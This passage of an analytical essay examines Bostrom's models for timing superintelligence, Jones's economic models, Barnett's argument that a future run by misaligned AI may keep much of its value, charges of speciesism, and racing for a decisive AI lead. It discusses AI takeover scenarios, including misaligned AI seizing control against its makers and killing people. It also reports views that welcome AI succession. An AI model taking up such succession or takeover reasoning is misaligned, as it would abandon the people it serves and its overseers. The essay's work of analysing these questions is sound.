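Bostrom considered this view at the end of his 2003 paper. If nobody alive would live long enough to benefit from settling space, he wrote, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives. That would be a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else.

But Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of a breakthrough in life extension within our lifetimes below 1%. People who survived until then might live for billions of years, so even a small chance of surviving could be worth a lot to people alive today. He concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian should emphasise speed, and should weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that a catastrophe kills everyone.

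*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) quantifies that balance. It leaves the impersonal analysis for later work, so it doesn't retract Bostrom's 2003 conclusion that existential risk matters far more than delay on the impersonal view. In the LessWrong comments on the paper, Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and wanted to know what that part implies.

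### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play roulette is safe, whereas we will all die if nothing changes.

In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never launch it. Without it, they have 40 more years to live on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy if the risk x satisfies

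(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97.1%. The threshold is so high because the prize is 35 times as long as the life at stake. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

Neither figure is enough to decide whether to launch now, because we could also launch later. A patient might accept surgery today with a 3% chance of survival if there were no other option, but not if the surgeon would be much better next year.

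### How long would Bostrom wait?

Bostrom's second model allows for waiting. Safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying at the usual rate. These are some of the delays that maximise life expectancy:

| Yearly cut in risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% risk | 50% risk | 95% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
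| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years in the top right cell. A commenter who rebuilt the model found that this was a misprint.)

Delays are short when research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, but they can also be short when research is very slow, because waiting barely lowers the risk. With no progress at all, launching immediately is best in the model even at a 95% risk, since a 5% chance of 1,400 years is worth 70 years.

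The model reduces to a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + k)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it, and k is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the rule says to launch at 18.6%. Starting from 20%, it takes eight months to get there.

These results depend heavily on m₀, the annual death rate. Bostrom sets it at 1/40, or 2.5%, because at that constant rate people live 40 more years on average. But real death rates rise steeply with age, and fewer than 1% of people die each year. His model therefore overstates the number of deaths during a short delay roughly threefold.

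If we instead use a death rate of 1%, to account for today's population ageing during the delay, the best delays become much longer. The table below compares the two death rates when research cuts the risk by 10% a year. It also includes two of Bostrom's refinements, which discount later years of life by 3% a year and treat life after superintelligence as twice as good.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, 2.5% die yearly | 20% risk, 1% die yearly | 50% risk, 2.5% die yearly | 50% risk, 1% die yearly |
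| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic model | 8 months | 8.6 years | 9.4 years | 17 years |
| With discounting | 2.6 years | 10.8 years | 11.3 years | 19.5 years |
| With discounting and better life | None | 1.6 years | 6.7 years | 10.3 years |

Discounting favours caution because most of a 1,400-year life is far away. At 3% a year, its expected value falls to about 33 years, and that of a 40-year life to 18. If the only choice is to build superintelligence now or never, the highest acceptable risk drops from 97% to 44%. But if life after superintelligence is much better, someone who discounts the future also wants it to begin sooner, so discounting can shorten the delay they would choose.

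Bostrom's last refinement is that extra years may be worth less to someone who already has many. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. He uses a curve from health economics in which a life twice as long is only about 1.7 times as valuable. Adding this to the other two refinements, with the death rate he assumes, lengthens the delay from nothing to 1.1 years at a 20% risk, and from 6.7 to 8.4 years at 50%. Even after the 8.4-year delay, the launch has about a one in five chance of killing everyone.

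### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the models so far, a year of research is equally useful whenever it happens. Bostrom thinks it will be most useful once artificial general intelligence exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with their work. He therefore recommends moving quickly to that point and pausing there briefly, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

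In one of his examples, the necessary AI is five years away and the risk starts at 50%. Ordinary research cuts the risk by 5% a year. Once the AI exists, progress is much faster for 1.3 years, roughly halving the risk, and then slows again. If people could skip the five years, the best plan in this model would be to do so, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26%. Taking the full five years before the same pause would lower the risk to 20%, but too many people would die in the meantime.

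This plan is dangerous if the pause might not happen. Someone who skips the five years and then can't pause, perhaps because a competitor is close behind, launches at a 50% risk. The burst of progress is also an assumption, although many safety researchers find it plausible and Greenblatt proposes pausing at a similar stage.

Safety tests could improve on a fixed delay. Bostrom modelled tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk, so very dangerous systems fail repeatedly and fairly safe ones mostly pass. The best policy is then to launch early after good results and wait longer after bad ones. This shortened the average delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years in one scenario and lengthened it from 3.9 to 5.1 years in another. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on them.

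The best launch date also differs from person to person. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks prioritising the worst off would favour an earlier launch. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate Bostrom expects superintelligence to bring, and can wait several years with almost no extra risk of dying. Some people also think a life of about seventy years is complete and living much longer adds little. Bostrom accepts that this view would favour a much later launch, but he suspects people hold it because old age now brings illness and loneliness.

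### Would higher incomes justify the risk?

Longer life is only one possible benefit of AI. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how much extinction risk would be worth taking for faster economic growth. The planner in his model gives some weight to people born later, but discounts the future enough that distant galaxies hardly matter.

In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed risk of extinction. Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. If the risk is 2% a year, it is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption, which is more than the 10% gain, so it is best not to start. If the risk is 1%, the equivalent loss is 6%, and it is worth using AI until people become rich enough to value their lives more highly.

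How long Jones's planner uses AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, the planner uses AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a one in three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, the planner stops after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%.

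Jones's second model has a single risk at the start, as Bostrom's does. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking for three possible benefits of AI:

| Value of each further doubling of income | 10% growth | Infinite income at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About the same as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
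| Half the last | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter of the last | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, caution is better if AI only makes people richer. Even infinite income isn't worth a 10% risk, because there is a limit to how much wellbeing money can buy. Halving the death rate changes this, because extra years of life don't lose value in the same way and people can weigh them directly against the risk of dying. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends much more on medicine than on economic growth.

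With less discounting, the acceptable risk in the middle row falls to 3.1% if AI brings only infinite income, but rises to 91% if it also halves the death rate. The risk rises in the second case because Jones compares using AI now with never using it, in which case every later generation would miss out on longer lives. He acknowledges that waiting may be better if research can make AI safer.

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), Jones assumed that someone will build advanced AI and asked how much to spend on making it safer. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than average income. He assumed that the risk of extinction was 1% over ten years and that spending could halve it, and he gave no weight to future generations. He calculated that the best level of spending was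 15.8% of GDP a year.

These inputs are guesses, so he also ran ten million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, although in a third of the simulations it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. His result supports safety spending more directly than a pause, but it shows that someone who cares only about people alive today can have strong reasons to reduce AI risk.

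### Would people accept Bostrom's gamble?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's choice of question. He thinks most people would be baffled by an offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

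Häggström also accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, which means promoting a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim is that we should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying maximises life expectancy under certain assumptions. Bostrom does say that his models don't support any particular policy by themselves. When Jan Kulveit predicted on LessWrong that people would still quote the paper as if the models did, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

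Bostrom replied to Kulveit that we can study the consequences of a choice without settling who ought to make it. That is a fair defence of the calculations, but not of the comparison with surgery, because a patient who takes a 20% risk does so with her own life, while a company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's.

Another commenter applied the simplest model to a plan to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The model favours the plan because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Almost everyone would consider this monstrous. Yet a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years gives the same average. The gamble seems worse than the plan if we care at all about later generations, because the plan leaves survivors who could have children.

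Bostrom answered that the model only shows when life expectancy rises, and that a higher life expectancy doesn't make a risk acceptable. He added that killing people in a lottery may be worse than allowing technology to advance, and that the lottery would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives. The commenter pointed out that the same problem arises in the more realistic models. If the risk starts at 50% and research cuts it by 5% a year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's basic timing model is when the risk has fallen to 32%, but few people would kill a third of humanity to extend the lives of the rest.

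Access to longer life might also be very unequal. Bostrom assumes in his averages that everyone gets it. If the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years and no one else's lifespan changed, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours.

### Children and the survival of humanity

Kulveit's main objection was that people alive today care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. A person-affecting view can count these wishes, since they belong to people who already exist.

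Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out. Grandparents might accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and grandchildren might accept an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. This seems right for relatives who are alive today, but it leaves out people's hopes for children they haven't had yet. He says the wish for humanity to survive belongs in the analysis he postponed.

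Oliver Habryka argued that this wish is too common to leave out. He thought almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died, even though this would shorten nobody's life. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on current citizens than on future ones, and often leave them large debts. Both can be right, because people may care much less about the distant future than about their families and still care a great deal about whether humanity has a future.

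Even modest concern for future generations makes the delay much longer. One commenter reran Bostrom's basic timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial extinction risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the delay rose from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch fell from nearly 19% to about 6%.

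### Other routes to a longer life

People alive today might be able to live much longer even without superintelligence. Several commenters suggested research on ageing, or cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. If either worked, far fewer lives would be lost to a delay.

Bostrom agrees this would justify a longer wait. In one of his scenarios with a 50% starting risk, the best pause is 1.3 years. If the death rate fell to 0.07% before the launch, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or nearly 15 with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%. He thinks existing methods of cryonic preservation may be good enough, but so few people use them that they hardly affect the total. Progress against ageing has been slow, and a new treatment would take years to pass clinical trials and reach most of the world.

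One critic complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although Bostrom admits it could change the best date considerably. The omission matters, because even a fairly small chance of success would reduce the expected loss from waiting. Bostrom also favours pausing late rather than early because AI that falls short of superintelligence might speed up research on ageing. A pause that stopped the training of more capable models but let biologists keep using existing ones would preserve some of that benefit.

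## Is a future run by misaligned AI a lost future?

Matthew Barnett thinks it is a mistake to equate extinction by AI with extinction by asteroid, as the usual astronomical case for delaying AI does. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to settle the universe, but AI that replaced humanity could build its own civilisation and spread at least as far as humans would have.

Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement. He considers the deaths of eight billion people an absolute disaster, but one that would fall on the present generation and leave the cosmic future intact. He therefore thinks we should weigh those deaths against the lives that faster medical progress could save. In one exchange he supposed that AI had a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would halve it. The pause would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point,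 but about 680 million people whom AI might have saved, or 8.3% of everyone alive, would die during it.

Barnett also compares human replacement by AI with the ordinary passing of generations. Everyone alive today will eventually die, and people who don't exist yet will run the world by their own values. He doesn't find it obvious that AI successors would be much worse than human ones.

Barnett reads Bostrom's argument as being about events that eliminate all intelligent life. But Bostrom's definition of existential risk also includes outcomes in which intelligent life survives and loses most of its potential. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) reports that Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes separated "x-risk", which threatens intelligent life of any kind, from "hx-risk", which threatens humans in particular. Whether a future run by misaligned AI is lost therefore depends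 on what the AIs would do with it. Humanity's replacement by flourishing AIs would be a human catastrophe but not an existential one in Bostrom's sense. It would be both if the AIs did nothing worthwhile with the galaxies.

### Putting a number on the AI future

Let v be the value of a future run by misaligned AI, as a fraction of the value of a good future. An asteroid strike has a v of 0, and a v of 1 means that the AI future would be just as good. If p is the chance of an AI takeover, the expected value of the future without a delay is

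(1 − p + p × v) × V

Preventing a takeover gains only the difference between the two futures, so a reduction in risk of d counts as d × (1 − v). The condition for a delay of T years becomes

d × (1 − v) > (1 − p + p × v) × (b + c) × T

where b is the background risk and c is the cosmic delay cost. With p at 10% and c at 10^-10, one percentage point of risk repays these delays:

| Value of the AI future (v) | No background risk | b = 0.01% | b = 0.1% |
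| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 250 million years | 250 years | 25 years |
| 0 | 110 million years | 110 years | 11 years |
| 0.5 | 53 million years | 53 years | 5 years |
| 0.9 | 10 million years | 10 years | 1 year |
| 0.99 | 1 million years | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| 1 | None | None | None |

Even if a future run by misaligned AI would have 99% of the value of a good future, reducing the risk of it by one percentage point would make up for the galaxies that recede out of reach during a million years of delay. Barnett's argument therefore does very little to revive astronomical waste as a reason to hurry.

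The value of v matters much more once background risk is included. If a future run by misaligned AI would be 99% as valuable as one without a takeover (v = 0.99), preventing a takeover protects only a hundredth of the future's value. A pandemic or war that destroyed civilisation during the delay would lose all of it, including whatever the AIs would have made. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, a delay that lowers the risk of takeover by one percentage point is then justified only if it lasts no more than about five weeks.

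The value of v at which a pause stops being worthwhile depends on how much the pause reduces the risk of AI takeover. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that a well-timed two-year pause could cut a 30% risk by at least ten percentage points. With b at 0.1%, that pause is worthwhile if v is below about 98%. Someone who rejects the pause because AIs would carry on civilisation therefore has to believe that AIs would do this almost exactly as well as humans would.

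If v is above 1, preventing a takeover makes the future worse, and a strict utilitarian should want the AIs to win. At exactly 1, as Barnett says, the cosmic future has the same value either way, so only present people matter to the comparison. But one critic pointed out that v would have to be extremely close to 1 for the fate of everyone alive today to decide the matter. If the future could hold 3 × 10^46 lives, eight billion is about 3 × 10^-37 of the total, so on the impersonal view v would have to equal 1 to 36 decimal places.

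Barnett replied that preventing a takeover now might only postpone it, in which case we gain only a further period of human control over the Earth, which is brief by astronomical standards. This reply matters only if an AI future is worth something. Suppose there is a 1% chance that avoiding a takeover now permanently secures a good future, and that humans otherwise lose control later. If an AI future is worthless, the 1% multiplies both what a delay could save and what it could lose, so a given reduction in risk justifies the same length of delay as before. If an AI future is worth half as much as a good one (v = 0.5), reducing takeover risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about a million years when the only loss is from receding galaxies, or one year when the background risk is 0.01% a year.

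### Is it speciesist to prefer a human future?

Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Philosophers developed the idea to criticise how people treat animals, and some technologists now apply it to AI. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense" (Jacobin, *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, 2024). Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has said that "we should not resist succession". Both appeal to a natural progression towards greater intelligence, as do the effective accelerationists who welcome AI successors.

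Barnett's charge relies on the utilitarian premise that wellbeing counts equally whoever has it, not on any theory of evolution. Given that premise, someone who counts replacement by AI as a total loss, without giving any reason to think the AIs' lives would be worth less, must be valuing the human species for its own sake. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* describes the preference for human values over AI values as "largely arbitrary and baseless" from an impartial standpoint. It suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the usual arguments to show how partial they sound.

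Barnett also doubts that most people care much about the human species. He imagines a choice between two scenarios. In the first, everyone alive gets another hundred years in utopia, then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the second, everyone lives two hellish years and dies painfully, and a new set of humans replaces them. He expects most people to prefer the first.

He is probably right, but mostly because he contrasts a utopia with a hell. If the scenarios differed only in whether our grandchildren or the aliens came next, many people would choose the grandchildren. Their reason could be attachment to particular families and traditions rather than to a biological category.

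The case for delay doesn't have to depend on species. In his larger 2003 estimate, Bostrom counted only simulated minds. Paul Christiano, who has written about which AIs would make good successors, notes that both sides can want AIs to fill the universe eventually. They disagree about how to choose those AIs. Someone can welcome a galaxy of happy digital minds and reject a galaxy of automated factories with nobody in them without discriminating by species.

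The charge does apply to people who would choose a human future even if they knew the AI one would be equally good. One of Barnett's critics readily accepted this, saying that he valued the continuation of human civilisation over an AI civilisation that had killed everyone, and that total utilitarianism was never his whole morality. That position is consistent, but people who hold it give up the claim that impartial arithmetic alone supports delay.

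An essay in AI Frontiers goes further, accepting that utilitarianism could recommend replacing humans with happier AIs and concluding that utilitarians in AI companies are an "insider threat". It cites estimates by the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch that roughly one in ten people working in AI would accept the end of humanity because they expect AI to be morally better than us, and about one in twenty because they expect it to be fitter to survive. These estimates are Critch's impressions, not survey results.

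The essay's alternative is Eigenism, the theory that we should care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected with them. This would make replacement by strangers very bad, however happy the strangers were. But people born in another galaxy a billion years from now would also have almost no connection with us, so we should care little about them too. An Eigenist can oppose AI takeover for the sake of people alive today and their near descendants, but can't easily appeal to the astronomical stakes.

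There may be room for both humans and AIs. The essay criticises a proposal by Carl Shulman and Bostrom to give 99.99% of resources to digital minds that gain far more wellbeing from them than we do, and 0.01% to humans. It compares the human share to a terrarium, but if the split applied to all the galaxies within reach, 0.01% would be about two million galaxies. A more serious problem is that misaligned AI might not keep such a bargain once it no longer needed human cooperation.

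### Would anyone be there to enjoy it?

An AI civilisation might build cities and starships but have no conscious members, a scenario Bostrom has called a "Disneyland without children". If only conscious experience has value, v would be 0 for such a civilisation.

Barnett thinks this objection rests on a confusion. Many effective altruists are functionalists, who hold that consciousness depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. A functionalist has no general reason to expect sophisticated AI agents to lack consciousness. Barnett says he has found very few articles by effective altruists that argue AIs won't be conscious and use this to support delay, and he suspects that more argue the opposite.

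He also considers someone who is certain that humans are conscious but thinks there is a 70% chance that AIs are. If everything else were equal, v would be 0.7, and at a background risk of 0.01%, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point would justify about 31 years of delay instead of 110. Barnett objects that everything else might not be equal, since AIs could have richer experiences than ours. This is possible, but nobody knows how to measure the richness of an AI's experience, so it doesn't justify raising v by any particular amount.

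The objection also depends on alignment making a difference. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett argued that AIs will do most of the work whether or not they are aligned, and that whether they are conscious will depend mainly on whether conscious AI is cheaper to build or better at the job. He expected these factors to be much the same whoever is in charge, and concluded that alignment research might be roughly neutral for a total utilitarian.

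Greenblatt replied that the workers would account for very little of the value. He expects most of it to come from people or AIs who set out to create good lives, because deliberately pursuing something produces far more of it than accident does. A civilisation that cared about this could study consciousness and then build minds that were as certain to be conscious as research allowed. The AIs that kept the economy running would use only a small share of the computing power. If he's right, whether AIs are conscious matters less than whether those in power want to create good lives.

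### What would the AIs want?

Christiano also distinguishes an AI that has moral value from one that wants good things. An AI could be conscious and deserve kind treatment, yet fill the universe with something worthless. He worries that compassion for AIs will make people forget this distinction, especially since developers can design an AI to seem sympathetic.

A standard example of a worthless goal is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Barnett suspects that this stereotype explains much of the belief that misaligned futures have little value. He points out that real AIs learn from human writing, so they will probably share many human moral concepts even if their exact preferences differ.

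Christiano thinks people who expect the best from AI are also relying on a comparison, to children who grow up, leave home and make strange new art. He says it would be just as accurate to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising some goal descended from profit. Companies have trained AI mainly to do useful work, and nothing guarantees that the goals left over from this training will be worth pursuing for their own sake.

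*Paperclips Can't Fight Back* makes the more hopeful argument that instrumental convergence could lead many kinds of AI with strange goals to spread diverse individual minds through the universe. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of AIs with very different goals to need many of the same things, such as energy and protection from attack. Safety researchers usually treat it as a danger. Spreading these minds would raise v if they lived well, but being useful to an AI wouldn't ensure that. Farmers have spread chickens to almost every country because they are useful, and most of the chickens live badly.

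In the Barnett discussion, the safety researcher Rohin Shah asked why total utilitarian values should do better under AIs with unknown values than under humans, some of whom are total utilitarians. He imagined a million possible value systems, of which humans and AIs each hold some. We already know that some humans hold the values of the person asking, while AIs would hold them only by luck.

Barnett answered that few humans are utilitarians, so AIs could easily be more utilitarian than we are. Greenblatt thinks a utilitarian minority may be enough. Suppose 10% of people want to create as many good lives as possible, and the other 90% compete for status. The 90% might spend their wealth on land on Earth or the most beautiful stars. The 10% could then buy most of the universe's computing power cheaply, because few others would want it.

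Barnett thinks selfish AIs could create good lives too, since an AI that makes itself happy adds as much happiness as one that makes others happy. He also expects that aligned AI could produce a small number of very rich humans, while unaligned AIs might form a far larger population with less wealth each. A total utilitarian could prefer the larger population. Greenblatt doubts that AIs will want happiness for themselves, because current training gives them preferences about outcomes in the world rather than about their own experiences. He adds that even two civilisations that both tried to maximise good experiences might disagree so much about which ones were good that each would value the other's efforts at a hundredth of its own, or less.

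Barnett's own moral view makes v higher. In the thread under Grace's post, he described himself as a preference utilitarian, who thinks value lies in getting what one wants, and an illusionist, who thinks consciousness as people usually imagine it is an illusion. On this view, a complex mind that wants only paperclips is better off when it gets them, and this has value.

Greenblatt granted that a paperclip future might then be worth something, but thought that possible futures could still differ in value by many orders of magnitude. The number of minds alone could produce a gap that large. A single AI that ruled the Virgo Supercluster would have one set of preferences to satisfy. Bostrom estimated that the same resources could run 10^38 human-like minds at once, each with its own preferences. For the two futures to be equally valuable, Barnett would have to count the AI's one enormous mind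 10^38 times as much as a human mind.

How an AI came to power is also evidence about what it values. Barnett observes that today's models are helpful and considerate in the vast majority of conversations, but v applies only to futures in which an AI has seized control against its makers' wishes. If it killed eight billion people to take control, it gave their wellbeing very little weight, and it would be surprising if it then devoted galaxies to the wellbeing of others. An AI that took power and left people unharmed would give us more reason for hope.

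### Christiano's estimate

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it the universe than take a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth nothing, v is at least 0.9 for such an AI.

He thinks some unaligned AIs would pass. His example is a civilisation that evolves inside a computer simulation of the Earth, which he admits is implausible as an engineering plan. Its members would have acquired their values in much the same way we did, so he sees no strong reason to expect theirs to be worse. He also feels that a good cosmic citizen might hand over the universe to such beings rather than run a large risk of extinction, as we would hope aliens in our position would do for us. These arguments do not apply to an AI that a company has trained to write software.

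When he forced himself to guess, Christiano said that AIs flourishing on their own terms might recover 25% of the value we would lose by failing at alignment, though further thought could move the figure down to 0% or above 90%. With v at 0.25 and a background risk of 0.01%, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point would justify about 80 years of delay, compared with 110 if the AI future were worthless. Another critic of Barnett supposed that misaligned AIs might keep humans alive and happy but care about nothing else we value, in which case we might get only a millionth of what aligned AI could have given us.

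No experiment lies behind either number, but v also depends on how well humans would do. Forethought's *Better Futures* separates the chance of surviving, meaning that we avoid a future of almost no value, from flourishing, the share of the best possible value that we reach if we do survive. In one of its examples we have a 99% chance of surviving but reach only 1% of the best possible value. The shortfall from poor flourishing is then nearly 10,000 times as large as the loss from failing to survive:

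(0.99 × 0.99) ÷ (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 9,800

If humans would achieve only 1% of the value of the best possible future, misaligned AI would need to achieve only 1% to match them. This is the best argument for a high v, because it doesn't require optimism about AI. But if good futures are so hard to reach that humans would mostly fail even when trying, AIs that aren't trying would probably do worse.

### Could it be worse than extinction?

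A misaligned future would have a negative v if it contained more suffering than happiness. Pain seems to have evolved because it controls behaviour well, and a superintelligence might give pain to the minds that work for it for the same reason. Humans also evolved empathy, which gives others some protection. An all-powerful AI with no equals would not need empathy, and its indifference could cause more suffering than any human tyrant could.

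AI could also make the universe worse without causing any pain. If other civilisations would otherwise settle some of the same galaxies and live well there, an expanding AI that created nothing of value would take those galaxies from them, whereas a nuclear war that ended humanity would leave them free for others.

When v is negative, reducing takeover risk is worth more than reducing the risk of an asteroid strike by the same amount. If v is −1, meaning that the AI future is as bad as a good future is good, lowering takeover risk by one percentage point justifies more than twice as much delay as it does when v is 0. If p is also above 50%, the future has negative expected value, and waiting would be an improvement even if it didn't lower the risk.

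### Does not knowing mean that the two futures are equal?

When critics asked for evidence that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one, Barnett answered that it could be far better or far worse, and that we have too little information to assume either. He recommended suspending judgement.

Suspending judgement doesn't give a v of 1. Suppose we think an AI future is equally likely to be worth 100 times as much as a human one or a hundredth as much. The average is about 50, which implies that we should speed up our replacement by AI. But if we measure the human future as a multiple of the AI one, the same uncertainty gives an average of about 50 in favour of the human future. Symmetric ignorance about the ratio can support either conclusion, depending on which future we use as the unit. To get an answer, we have to make some judgement about how valuable each future would be.

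Christiano's main reason for preferring aligned AI, even to an unaligned AI that is probably good, is that people who keep control can still decide to hand it over later, while an unaligned AI is unlikely to give it back. Suppose an AI future is equally likely to be worthless or twice as good as a human one. The average v is 1, so neither choice looks better today. But people who found out which was true before deciding would keep control in the bad case and hand it over in the good one, for an average of 1.5. Even a 1% chance of finding out would be worth half a percent of the value of a human future, enough to justify about 50 years of delay at a background risk of 0.01% a year.

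This assumes that people would use the time to find out, and would act on the answer even if it favoured the AIs. Barnett doubts this, because he thinks the extra time could just as easily go into entrenching existing biases and human dominance. If he is right, the option to hand over control later is worth less, but keeping control would still be better than giving it up unless that option were nearly worthless.

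Barnett is right that a utilitarian can't assume v is 0, and that many arguments for delay have done so. But he can reject a pause that works as well as Greenblatt hopes only if v is within a few percent of 1 or above it. What we know about how AIs get their goals, and about the kind of AI that would seize power, suggests that v is much lower. His doubts about whether a pause would reduce the risk are a better reason to oppose one, and they don't depend on what AIs would do with the galaxies.

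## Do cosmic stakes justify racing to build superintelligence first?

Even an AI that does what its makers intend will serve some people's aims rather than others'. If the first superintelligence gives its owners control of the lightcone (the part of the universe that anything starting from Earth could ever affect), the value of the future may depend on who those owners are. Someone who trusts their own company or country far more than its rivals could conclude that winning the race matters more than almost anything else. One percent of the lives that could fill the Virgo Supercluster is 3 × 10^44, so even a slightly better chance of winning seems to outweigh any harm on Earth.

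This reasoning assumes that a lead in AI becomes decisive, that whoever dominates Earth also gets the resources of space, that the winner controls the AI, and that a rival's future would be much worse than the winner's.

### From Altman's remark to national strategy

The best-known statement of the idea came from Sam Altman, who used it to argue for limiting what the winner could keep. In May 2019 he told the journalist Connie Loizos that if OpenAI built artificial general intelligence, it might capture the light cone of all future value in the universe, and that no single group of investors should have that. He was defending OpenAI's new structure, which capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and left anything beyond the caps to a non-profit.

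Altman has also talked inside OpenAI about colonising the light cone, according to an unnamed source in The Information's *Altman On Dyson Spheres, Colonizing the 'Light Cone'*. But in May 2025 OpenAI said it no longer needed the profit cap, which had suited a world with "one dominant AGI effort". OpenAI had a financial reason to make this argument, and Advisor Perspectives' *OpenAI can not have money both ways* (2025) noted that investors might be cheering, so the statement is weak evidence about how AI will develop. Still, a company that expects many successful competitors can't easily justify haste by claiming that the first to succeed will take everything.

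Governments and companies that argue for racing usually talk about power on Earth. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 described a race for global dominance that America had to win. Dario Amodei, who now wants to pace AI development, came closer to the winner-takes-all argument in January 2025. He wrote that if China were denied advanced chips, America and its allies might for a time be the only ones with the most capable AI, and that they might make this advantage last because AI can help build better AI.

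The cosmic version is more common among people who write about the long-term future. The EA Forum essay *The most important thing we'll ever do* argues that whoever gets to space first will control vast resources.

### Would being first be decisive?

In most industries, competitors eventually catch up with the leader. AI could change this if AIs and robots did nearly all the work, because an economy could then turn its output into more workers, and larger economies would grow faster than smaller ones. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) models this with the formula

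Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start and k sets the pace. Suppose one country has 60% of world output and initially grows at 10% a year, while everyone else together has 40% and grows at 6.7%. After nine years the leader has 86% of world output, and less than a year later it has 98%. Its output would become infinite after ten years, so the formula can only describe the period before growth meets physical limits.

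The leader needs to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. America has about a quarter, but Forethought thinks AI could raise its share to around 70% if it did for America what the Industrial Revolution did for Britain. America and its allies together already have more than half.

Forethought's main reason for doubt is that followers can copy what the leader has to invent. The Chinese company DeepSeek based its R1 model on American training techniques, and OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of its performance. American companies would also want to sell AI services to foreign factories, so German workers might build the new robots in Germany. To prevent all this, the US government would have to block profitable sales, even to friendly democracies. Forethought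 thinks such restrictions are most likely if an alliance tries to outgrow authoritarian states, or if a small group seizes power in a coup.

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects much less copying, because once AIs do all the research, no human employees will know the secrets and no human spies will be able to join the team. The commenter thinks even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

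That condition may be hard to meet. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that if America clearly began to pull away, China might try to stop it by force while it still could. A lead is therefore more likely to start a war the more decisive it looks.

### Who would get the Sun and the galaxies?

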